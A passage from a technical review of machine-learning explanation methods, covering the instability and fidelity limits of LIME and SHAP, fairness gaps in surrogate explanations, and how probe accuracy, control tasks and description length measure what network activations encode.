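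Garreau and von Luxburg showed that a feature can disappear from LIME's explanation even when the model uses it. They tested f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight added features that don't affect f. At a bandwidth of ν = 1, LIME gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equal in size. At ν = 0.53, x₂'s coefficient was zero and x₁'s was not. They advise against reading much into the size of LIME's coefficients.

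Their second paper limits this result. The default code bases its weights on how many features fall in a different bin from x. With those weights, the kernel width drops out of the formula for linear networks, so it can neither hide a feature nor reverse its sign. For non-linear models, the width can still reverse a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this happen when they fitted a smooth non-linear regression to a wine dataset and explained one prediction at many widths.

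They recommend a large width, because all the coefficients shrink to zero as the width does. With p bins, the coefficient at very large widths approaches

p/(p − 1) × (average f over samples in x's bin for feature j − average f over all samples)

Both averages let the other features range over the whole dataset. The result is stable, but it describes typical inputs that share one feature's range with x more than it describes x's surroundings. Shrestha and colleagues object that even LIME's default kernel width is too large to count as local. The objection is reasonable, since a wide kernel gives up the locality that was the reason for using LIME, but narrowing the kernel makes this encoding unreliable.

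### Why repeated runs disagree

LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same film give different coefficients. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that Tan and colleagues traced LIME's uncertainty to three sources: noise from the random draw, the choice of how close the samples are to the input, and differences between the inputs being explained.

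Sampling error is more likely to change the order in which LIME ranks two patches when their coefficients are close. Suppose the true coefficients are 0.12 and 0.10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. LIME will rank the patches in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. In the simplified analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Using four times as many samples would therefore halve the error and reduce wrong rankings to about 8% of runs.

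The proven guarantees are much weaker than the results in practice. For default LIME with ten features, four bins and a network whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the theorem in Garreau and von Luxburg requires more than 10¹⁹ samples to ensure that the coefficients are within 0.1 of their limit with 95% probability. In their experiments, the average over 100 runs of 5,000 samples each already agreed with the predicted values. The theorem therefore shows that the explanations converge as the number of samples grows, but it doesn't help choose that number.

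SHAP has the same problem. An exact calculation for 50 patches needs the network's output on 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations, so in practice the regression uses a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee suggest enforcing the infinite weights as constraints, which makes the values add up to the network's output even when the sample is tiny and the individual values are badly wrong. A correct total therefore isn't evidence that the calculation has converged.

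Agreement between runs is weak evidence too. In the five-bin example, LIME would put the coefficient close to zero every time.

### What richer surrogates gain and cost

The natural repair for the AND network is to add a term for the combination of inputs. With the surrogate φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + φ₁₂x₁x₂, AND has φ₁₂ = 1 and φ₁ = φ₂ = 0, while OR has φ₁ = φ₂ = 1 and φ₁₂ = −1. Both fits are exact, and the two networks now have different explanations. But a film with 50 patches has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Someone has to choose which of these to keep, and readers have to interpret terms that don't describe any single part of the film.

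HF-LIME, the method of Shrestha and colleagues, allows both bends and combinations. It fits a spline model built from hinge functions such as (z − t)₊, which is zero below t and rises in a straight line above it. It also draws its samples from a ball around x, instead of reweighting samples from a wider area. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, so comparing all three helps to separate the two changes. These are the average RMSEs in predicted probability for a neural network with three hidden layers, at LIME's default width:

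| Dataset | LIME | LEMON (linear, ball sampling) | HF-LIME (hinges, ball sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

Most of the gain comes from the change in sampling. LEMON's error is between 37% and 77% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's hinges reduce the error by a further 26% on wine and by less than 10% on diabetes, credit and liver. They increase it on breast cancer, although the paper describes HF-LIME as consistently the best. Some of the gain over LIME may come from testing on the sampling distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME share, but that can't explain the differences between those two.

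At narrower widths and for other classifiers, the hinges sometimes help much more. With a width of 0.5, they cut the error for the neural network from 0.142 to 0.051 on the wine dataset, but only from 0.152 to 0.140 on the credit dataset. Averaged over all datasets, all widths and three types of classifier, HF-LIME's RMSE is 32% lower than LEMON's.

Shrestha and colleagues say that the spline model is about as interpretable as a linear one, but their experiments measured only error. They also reduce the model to a contribution for each feature or interaction by aggregating the hinge coefficients, which can undo the benefit of using splines. For example, the straight line z − t can be written as a pair of hinges, (z − t)₊ − (t − z)₊, with coefficients of 1 and −1. If aggregating means adding, a feature with a constant slope of 1 would get a contribution of 0. The RMSE measures the error of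 the full spline model, and the summary that a user reads may be much less faithful.

### The gap between a gradient and its smoothed version

Some explanations use a surrogate that nobody fits explicitly. A heat map of the gradient of a network's output with respect to each pixel looks grainy for most image networks. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. With enough noisy copies, the result is the gradient of a surrogate, the network's output averaged over the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, averaging multiplies the height of a ripple sin(ωx) in the network's function by exp(−ω²s²/2). At s = 1, a slow ripple with ω = 1 keeps 61% of its height and one with ω = 3 keeps about 1%. Removing these fast changes makes the heat map easier to read, but the network's output may depend on them.

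Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define the explanation gap between a network f and a smoothed surrogate f̃ as

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Most methods never produce f̃ itself, so as a substitute the paper measured the difference in average spatial frequency between the raw gradient's heat map and the explanation's. Grainier maps have a higher average frequency.

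The results are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10⁴. On a plain convolutional network, the raw gradient had a frequency of 0.390. The gap was 0.104 for SmoothGrad, 0.007 for integrated gradients, and 0.097 for GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from part of the network. GradCAM had the largest gap on two pretrained networks, 0.130 on ResNet-50 and 0.041 on a vision transformer.

A large gap is good evidence that an explanation has altered the gradient's texture, but a small gap is much harder to interpret because Mehrpanah and colleagues' measure ignores shifts and rotations of the heat map. This is a weakness for checking faithfulness, although they count it as an advantage. A map that highlighted the left lung instead of the right, with the same texture, would have a gap of zero.

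They also smoothed the network itself by training a version with a rounded activation function in place of the usual one, which has a sharp corner at zero. The frequency of the raw gradient fell from 0.390 to 0.202, with no gap because there was no surrogate, and SmoothGrad's gap fell to 0.005. However, the smoother network has different weights and may make different mistakes. To use this method, a hospital would have to replace the system whose prediction it needs to explain.

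## Does a high fidelity score show that an explanation is right?

A surrogate can match the network on 99% of the test inputs and still give the wrong reasons. This can happen when the test inputs are unlike real ones, or when two features are so closely correlated that the surrogate can reproduce the network's answers from the one the network ignores.

### Altered inputs may not look real

LIME greys out patches of a chest X-ray, producing images unlike any patient's X-ray. A grey patch over healthy lung hides the lung markings, so a network might raise its pneumothorax score, and the surrogate would give that patch a negative coefficient. An R² near 1 would show that the surrogate predicts the network's response to grey patches well, but not that the network processes an ordinary X-ray this way.

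Tabular data has the same problem. If LIME changes each feature independently, it can produce a patient record in which the lower blood-pressure reading exceeds the upper one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises researchers to report how they generated the altered inputs and kept them close to real data. Researchers have also built models that behave differently on real and altered inputs, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites work in which SHAP values understated a model's reliance on a protected attribute, such as race.

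Deletion and insertion tests need no surrogate, so they also work for heat maps. In a deletion test, the researcher greys out patches of the image in order of their claimed importance and plots the network's output after each step. If the explanation is correct, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve counts as good. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area counts as good. After a few deletions, however, the image no longer resembles the training data. The output may have fallen because the network relied on the deleted patches, or because it can't process such an unfamiliar image properly.

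Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) used similar scores for text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the network's confidence after removing the words that an explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency measures how well the network does with only those words. "Soft" versions of both scores mask part of each word's vector, in proportion to its importance, instead of deleting whole words. They converted records of criminal defendants into text and found that deletion-based scores differed significantly between men and women in 63% of runs, compared with fewer than 40% for the soft versions. The explanations were the same for both kinds of score, so the way of removing words affected the result. A partly masked word isn't real text either, so the soft scores probably reduce the problem without eliminating it.

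A more thorough remedy is to retrain the network, as in the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR). Researchers remove from every image the patches that an explanation ranks highest, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how far accuracy falls. The new network is trained on images with grey patches, so the patches shouldn't cause errors just by being unfamiliar. A large fall suggests that the removed patches held information about the label that the rest of the image lacks.

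But ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the original network detects pneumothorax only from the chest drain, and every film in the dataset with a drain also lacks lung markings. An explanation that ranks the drain first is correct, but once the drains are removed, a new network can learn to use the missing lung markings and be just as accurate, so the explanation gets a bad score. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label, since a drain-shaped gap is as informative as a drain.

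The best argument for using altered inputs is that the network does give an output for them, and that changing one feature while holding the others fixed is often the only way to find out which feature the network uses.

### Different reasons with the same score

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can use the wrong feature. In their example, two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal and follow a normal distribution with mean 0. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The model and the explanation agree on every real input, although they use different features.

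The correlation needn't be perfect. If x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ, the two rules agree on a share

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

of the inputs. This is 86% for ρ = 0.9 and 95.5% for ρ = 0.99. If the researcher samples the two features independently, agreement drops to 50% and exposes the mistake. The advice to stay close to real data is therefore bad advice in this case. When two features always go together, any input that could tell the explanations apart is by definition unlike the data.

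Explanation methods often disagree, as the low rank correlations in Krishna and colleagues' comparison showed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also notes that methods can give divergent attributions for the same model and input. This doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they may measure different things. For the linear network in the binning example, LIME's 3.33λ and SHAP's 0.5λ were each correct for the quantity that the method measures. They become misleading when a user reads both as "the importance of the feature".

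Explanations also vary between networks that are equally accurate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best loss observed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* found that models in the same set could have noticeably different attribution maps. Changing the random initial weights tended to cause the most variation, while shuffling the training data generally caused less. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites cases where two models had nearly identical accuracy, but a feature had a positive attribution in one and a negative attribution in the other.

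These explanations may all be right, each about its own network. A hospital that uses one of the networks needs the explanation of that network. The variation matters more to a researcher who wants to learn about the disease, since another training run might have suggested a different cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes fixing a library of concepts before training, so that every run expresses its output through the same concepts. That makes explanations easier to compare, though two runs can still give the same concept different weights.

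Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, would keep a set of explanations with similar fidelity and combine them. Here "fidelity" means closeness to the true relationships in the data, not to a network. Li's argument for a set is that any single simplified explanation can fail when the data change. Suppose an explanation's predictions are about as accurate as the true model's overall, to within ε₀, but their loss is higher by at least δ on some group of inputs. If a share λ of new cases is drawn from that group and the rest from the old data, the explanation's extra loss is at least

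λδ − ε₀

This is 0.09 when δ = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2. Combining explanations may help if each fails on different inputs, but it can't show which one is right about a particular network. For Lakkaraju and Bastani's model, a combined explanation could assign some importance to both features, although the model uses only x₂.

### Averages that hide groups of people

A surrogate's errors may also fall mainly on one group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this on four datasets, with either a logistic regression or a neural network as the model to explain. They measured fidelity by the agreement rate. These are LIME's results, in percentage points:

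| Prediction (groups compared) | Average gap between groups, logistic regression | Average gap between groups, neural network | Worst group's shortfall from the overall average, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam (five racial groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending (two racial groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

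Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case, so a high average did not rule out large gaps between groups. The group with the worse explanations isn't always a minority. On the income data, the gap of 20.6 points between groups and that group's shortfall of 6.9 points below the average imply that it makes up about two-thirds of the people.

SHAP showed no fidelity gaps between groups when it used every feature, but this is weak evidence in its favour. Its values add up to the model's output at the input being explained, so a fidelity score measured only at that input will be perfect for every group. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to a subset of the features.

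A surrogate whose average error differs between groups also misrepresents the network's fairness. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the surrogate approves 60% of men and 50% of women. The surrogate overstates approvals for women by ten points, so it shows a difference of ten points between the sexes when the real one is twenty. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error about the difference in approval rates exactly equals the difference between its average errors for the two groups.

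One method for reducing the gaps fits LIME's linear model, finds the samples it gets wrong, and refits it with extra copies of those samples. This narrowed the gaps for the neural network on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. Balancing the groups before fitting a global decision tree didn't help consistently.

Later results also show gaps, but of different sizes. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used the same income data and found gaps of about 7 to 8 points between men and women for LIME and a neural network, well below the earlier 20.6. In the paper's simulations, a shortage of training data from one group produced a gap of at most 1.6 points, but the gap reached 27.6 points when the relationship between an input and the outcome differed strongly between the groups. Collecting more data from a neglected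 group may therefore do little to improve the fidelity of its explanations if the network has to treat the groups differently to be accurate.

Two other studies compared explanation quality between groups using a broader set of measures. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) found a significant difference on at least one measure in 56% of 36 combinations of method, model and dataset. Dhaini and colleagues tested five language models and found significant differences between male and female inputs in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. These totals include measures of complexity and robustness, so they don't show how often fidelity itself differed.

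### Matching the network and matching the data

Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate had high fidelity but predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to them. The abstract refers to "several cases" of this, but the reported results contain only this one. On an artificial dataset where y is x·sin(x) plus noise, the network fitted the data well (R² = 0.98), while the surrogate and the direct linear model both had an R² of about −0.01. The linearity score was also −0.01, which correctly showed that no straight line could fit the network's output.

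The insurance result may partly reflect a badly fitted network. If both linear models are least-squares fits on the data used to score them, they are identical unless the network's errors follow a linear pattern. The surrogate's R² is 0.11 below the direct model's, and the network's R² of 0.87 leaves 0.13 unexplained. On that assumption, a linear correction could remove about 85% of the network's squared error (0.11/0.13).

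Eshbaugh's third experiment used California house prices. The network and the surrogate were trained on areas in the middle 80% by income, then tested on the richest and poorest tenths. The surrogate's fidelity, measured by the linearity score, was about 0.65 both in the middle range and in the richest areas. But it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range, where its error was 0.199 higher, and more accurately in the richest areas, where its error was 0.086 lower.

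A surrogate is meant to match the network, so none of this counts against it as an explanation of the network. If a network wrongly relies on a chest drain to predict pneumothorax, a good surrogate should do the same, so that a doctor can see the fault. A surrogate that predicted the disease better than the network might be a useful diagnostic tool, but it would hide the fault. Eshbaugh's results do count against using a faithful surrogate as a guide to actual insurance costs or house prices.

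### What law students believed

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether a high-fidelity explanation could mislead people who know the subject. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. It was a set of if-then rules, not a neural network, so they could show it to people directly.

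Of these students, 41 saw either the model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
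| Explanation 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students for each version, the percentages are rough, but the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The students knew the fidelity of the explanations they saw and had been warned that these showed correlations, not causes. Their written answers suggest that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

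One could object that Lakkaraju and Bastani designed these explanations to mislead, which an ordinary surrogate doesn't do. But an ordinary method that looks only for fidelity and simplicity has no reason to prefer the right feature when another works equally well. They also show when a misleading explanation must exist. The best explanation that leaves out race and gender and includes the facts users want has an error of at most

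L + 2ε_R + ε_A

Here L is the error of the best explanation of any kind, and ε_R is how often the best acceptable model disagrees with the real one. The term ε_A is the extra error from also having to explain that acceptable model in an acceptable way. If L and ε_R are each 1% and ε_A is 0.5%, the formula gives 3.5%, so an explanation with at least 96.5% fidelity could hide the model's use of race and gender.

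Letting users ask further questions may help. When six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, including ones organised by race and gender, only one student trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how well this works.

### Tests with a known answer

To test whether fidelity tracks correctness, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know, such as the bail model. An explanation is right about a fact in the table if it includes or leaves out that fact as the model does. Explanations 1 and 2 are each wrong about two of the four facts. Explanation 3 is wrong about all four, yet its fidelity is higher than explanation 1's. The three scores span only 1.6 percentage points, so a user who saw only the scores would have little reason to suspect that one explanation was much worse. Three explanations of one model are too few to show how often this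 happens.

Many benchmarks fix the correct answer in the data instead of the model. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula:

850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

The four features are independent and evenly spread over fixed ranges, so the average size of each one's true SHAP value is its coefficient times a quarter of its range. This is 25 for utilization and 24 for delinquencies. Li trained five kinds of model to low error and applied SHAP to each. For two of them, a support vector machine and a convolutional network, SHAP ranked delinquencies above utilization. Li concludes that finite data can't show which explanation is true. But the formula is the right explanation of the data, and a trained model may have learned something slightly different, so SHAP could have described all five models correctly and still failed to match the formula.

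GECO, a set of sentence pairs that Dhaini and colleagues used, largely avoids this problem. The two sentences in each pair differ only in words such as "he" and "she", so any network that identifies the gender well must be using those words. Wilming and colleagues used GECO to show that retraining parts of a language model can help explanations pick out those words more accurately.

On GECO, the soft faithfulness scores differed significantly between male and female sentences in more than 95% of runs. Differences were also common for models trained only on GECO, which makes biased training text a less likely cause. The correct explanation for both sentences in a pair is the gendered words. Either the methods found those words more reliably for one gender, or the scores depended on something other than finding them. Counting how often each method ranked the gendered words first would help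 to distinguish these possibilities, but none of the seven measures Dhaini and colleagues used makes that comparison. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* notes more generally that established ways of checking faithfulness typically need known attributions, artificial benchmarks or a single model, which limits their use on real data.

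## What does a probe's accuracy measure?

A probe's accuracy measures how often the probe's predictions match the labels in a dataset, unlike a surrogate's fidelity score, which at least compares the surrogate with the network. If a researcher trains a probe to predict patients' sex from the activations of a chest X-ray network, the accuracy is calculated from the probe's predictions and the hospital's records, without using the network's diagnoses. It depends on the activations, the probe and the probe's training data, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

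### How researchers train a probe

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the network as f, its activation at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a separate function g that maps f_l(x) to a property z. The researcher runs the trained network on inputs labelled with z, stores the activations of one layer and trains g to predict z from them. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe gives the correct label. The probe's accuracy is the share of new inputs for which g predicts z correctly.

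Much of the debate about probes concerns language models and one simple property, a word's part of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so predicting its part of speech requires some information about the rest of the sentence.

Early researchers took high accuracy as a sign that the activations were good-quality representations of the property, or that information about the property was readable or extractable. Belinkov notes that they often left these terms undefined. Some took low accuracy to mean that the network didn't represent the property. Some thought that a linear probe would reveal features the network uses, while a more complex probe might infer features the network doesn't use.

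### A strong probe can learn the task itself

A probe is also a trained model, and it may perform computation that the researcher credits to the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, the activations are just the pixels of the X-ray, and the probe is a second deep network. High accuracy would then show only that the second network had learned to read X-rays.

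In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested probes on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, and on a copy whose weights they had reset to random numbers. On the random copy, a probe with a hidden layer tagged 47.9% of words correctly, while always guessing the most common tag would score only 12.6%. The random copy had learned no grammar, but it gives different words different activations, so the probe could learn for itself which tags go with them. The same kind of probe scored 94.0% on the trained GPT-2, which is more informative when compared with the 47.9% on the random copy.

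### No layer adds information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the distinction between reading a property and learning the task is a mistake. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information I(T;R) between the label T and the activation R. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe is an approximation to that distribution, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also describes it. The probe's cross-entropy splits into two parts:

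H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains about the label when R is known. The second term is the average cost, in bits, of using the probe's probabilities q instead of the true ones p, and it is never negative. It follows that

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

A probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and more accurate probabilities give a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is.

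In the same framework, a network's activations R can't contain more information about the label T than the input S does. This is the data-processing inequality, I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). If every input gets distinct activations, one could in principle recover the input from them, and the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues prove this equality for BERT, a language model, assuming that no two of its activation vectors are identical. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much a sentence reveals about its grammar, and would give the same result for any network that kept its inputs distinct.

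The equality depends on that assumption, which ignores rounding in computer arithmetic. An image network that averages over large areas may also discard a lot of information. The inequality holds without the assumption, so the better results of Alain and Bengio's probes at deeper layers must still come from information being easier to extract there.

The practical results also suggest that a probe's accuracy reflects how well it extracts information. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT in eleven languages with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In English, a word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of entropy. Their best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT's activations and 0.39 with fastText's vectors, a gain of 0.16 bits from context. In Turkish, however, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText 0.23. Under the same assumption, BERT's activation identifies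 the word, so its mutual information with part of speech can't be lower than the fastText vector's. The BERT probe's estimate was therefore further from the true value, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study ease of extraction and that the field needs a formal definition of it, but they don't attempt to give one.

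### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that fits. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information from X to Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach with X as input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. With linear predictors and a fixed Gaussian error, I_V is R² times the variance of Y.

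Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing until someone decrypts it.

The same effect appears in two layers of an invented X-ray network. Suppose an early layer has a unit L that is 1 when there is fluid on the left side of the chest and 0 otherwise, and a unit R that does the same for the right. Each is 1 in half of the films, independently. A probe is trained to predict whether there is fluid on exactly one side. L and R determine this completely, so they hold one bit of information about it. But a linear probe can do no better than answer "50%" for every film, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose the next layer keeps L and R and adds a unit u = max(0, L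 + R − 1), which is 1 only when both sides have fluid. The sum L + R − 2u is 1 for fluid on exactly one side and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe can now recover the whole bit, even though the mutual information is one bit at both layers.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an activation can have high total information about a property but little usable information if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form.

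This definition makes the choice of probe explicit but doesn't determine which probe to use. Results for linear probes and for deep probes are both correct, each for its own V. The best argument for linear probes is that the network's next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so information that a linear probe can read is also easily available to the network. Researchers test separately whether the network uses that information, for example by erasing it.

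### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang approached the problem by measuring how much a probe can learn on its own. Their network was ELMo, a language model with two layers that take a word's context into account. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag out of the 45 used for parts of speech, and kept that tag in every sentence. If "cat" happens to draw "verb", every "cat" is a verb. The tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are percentages for ELMo's first layer:

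| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so its extra accuracy on parts of speech may come from a greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

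Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). The first layer may therefore not represent parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer and is a strong clue to a word's part of speech. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on what the probe can learn as well as on the representation.

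Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language, since people have to learn which words are nouns, and that selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly. This is a good reason not to choose a probe by selectivity alone. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a large hidden layer was 3.3 points more accurate than a simpler one, but its selectivity was −0.7, compared with 6.6 for the simpler probe. Some of the extra accuracy may come from real syntax that the simpler probe can't express. The control accuracy is still worth reporting beside the main result, as a warning that the probe may be memorising.

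Control tasks are also hard to apply to other kinds of data. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences. With chest X-rays, giving each film a random label would be useless, because no test film would have appeared in training and every probe would score at chance. A researcher could instead give each patient a random label and test on other films of the same patients, but the control would then measure how well the probe recognises patients.

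### A high control score from a method meant to be selective

Selectivity rests on the assumption that only the probe can solve the control task, so that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Li and colleagues found evidence against this. Their method, probing via prompting, has no separate classifier. It leaves GPT-2's weights fixed, adds the word in question after the sentence, and trains a prefix of 200 artificial word vectors that steer GPT-2 towards producing the right tag as its next symbol. They expected it to learn little by itself. On the control task it scored 74.48%, the highest of the three methods they compared:

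| Method | Trained GPT-2, part of speech | Trained GPT-2, control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, part of speech | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the random-network test, because on a random network it barely beats guessing the most common tag. To find out why the two tests disagree, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random network, and all three methods did much worse than on the trained one. Control accuracy must therefore depend on the activations as well as the probe, presumably because a trained network makes it easier to tell which word is which.

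Hewitt and Liang's figures are consistent with this. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives linear probes a control-task accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second.

The random-network test also has a weakness. A prefix works by steering computations the network already performs, and a random network has no useful ones to steer. Li and colleagues suggest something similar as a possible explanation. The low scores in the last two columns may therefore mean only that prompting fails on a random network, and they don't establish that prompting learns nothing by itself on a trained one.

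### Measuring the effort as well as the result

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them in blocks. The first block costs log₂K bits a label, where K is the number of possible labels, because Bob has nothing to learn from yet. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the first block has t₁ labels, the total, called the online code, is

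L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that predicts well after seeing only a few examples makes the later blocks cheap.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels in four blocks, with activations from two different networks:

| Block | Labels | Network A, bits per label | Network A, cost | Network B, bits per label | Network B, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
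| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.6 | 240 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 380 | | 580 |

The final loss is 0.2 bits per label for both networks, so comparing the fully trained probes would show no difference. The code is 200 bits shorter for network A because a probe can extract the property from its activations more easily.

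Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and the control task. Their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%) when given ELMo's initial word vectors, which don't yet take account of context. But the code was shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. A second kind of code, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. That method prunes the probe to shorten the code, and the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

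Code lengths were also more stable than accuracies. Which of ELMo's two contextual layers gave the higher accuracy depended on the random seed used in training, but the first layer consistently gave the shorter code. Encoding the random tags took 302,000 bits with the starting vectors and 717,000 with the second contextual layer, which is further evidence that results on the control task depend on the activations.

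A description length still depends on the probe and the amount of data. If Alice had another 9,000 labels to send at 0.2 bits each, the totals in the example would become 2,180 and 2,380 bits. The gap would still be 200 bits, but network B's code would be only 9% longer than A's instead of 53%.

### How much data a comparison needs

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the datasets in common collections of probing tasks range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Small test sets can easily produce a false ranking of probes. Suppose two probes disagree about 60 of 1,000 test films, with one right on 35 of these and the other on 25. Their accuracies differ by one percentage point. McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where exactly one probe is right, gives (35 − 25)²/60 = 1.67, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5%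 level. With 4,000 films and the same proportions, the statistic would be 6.67.

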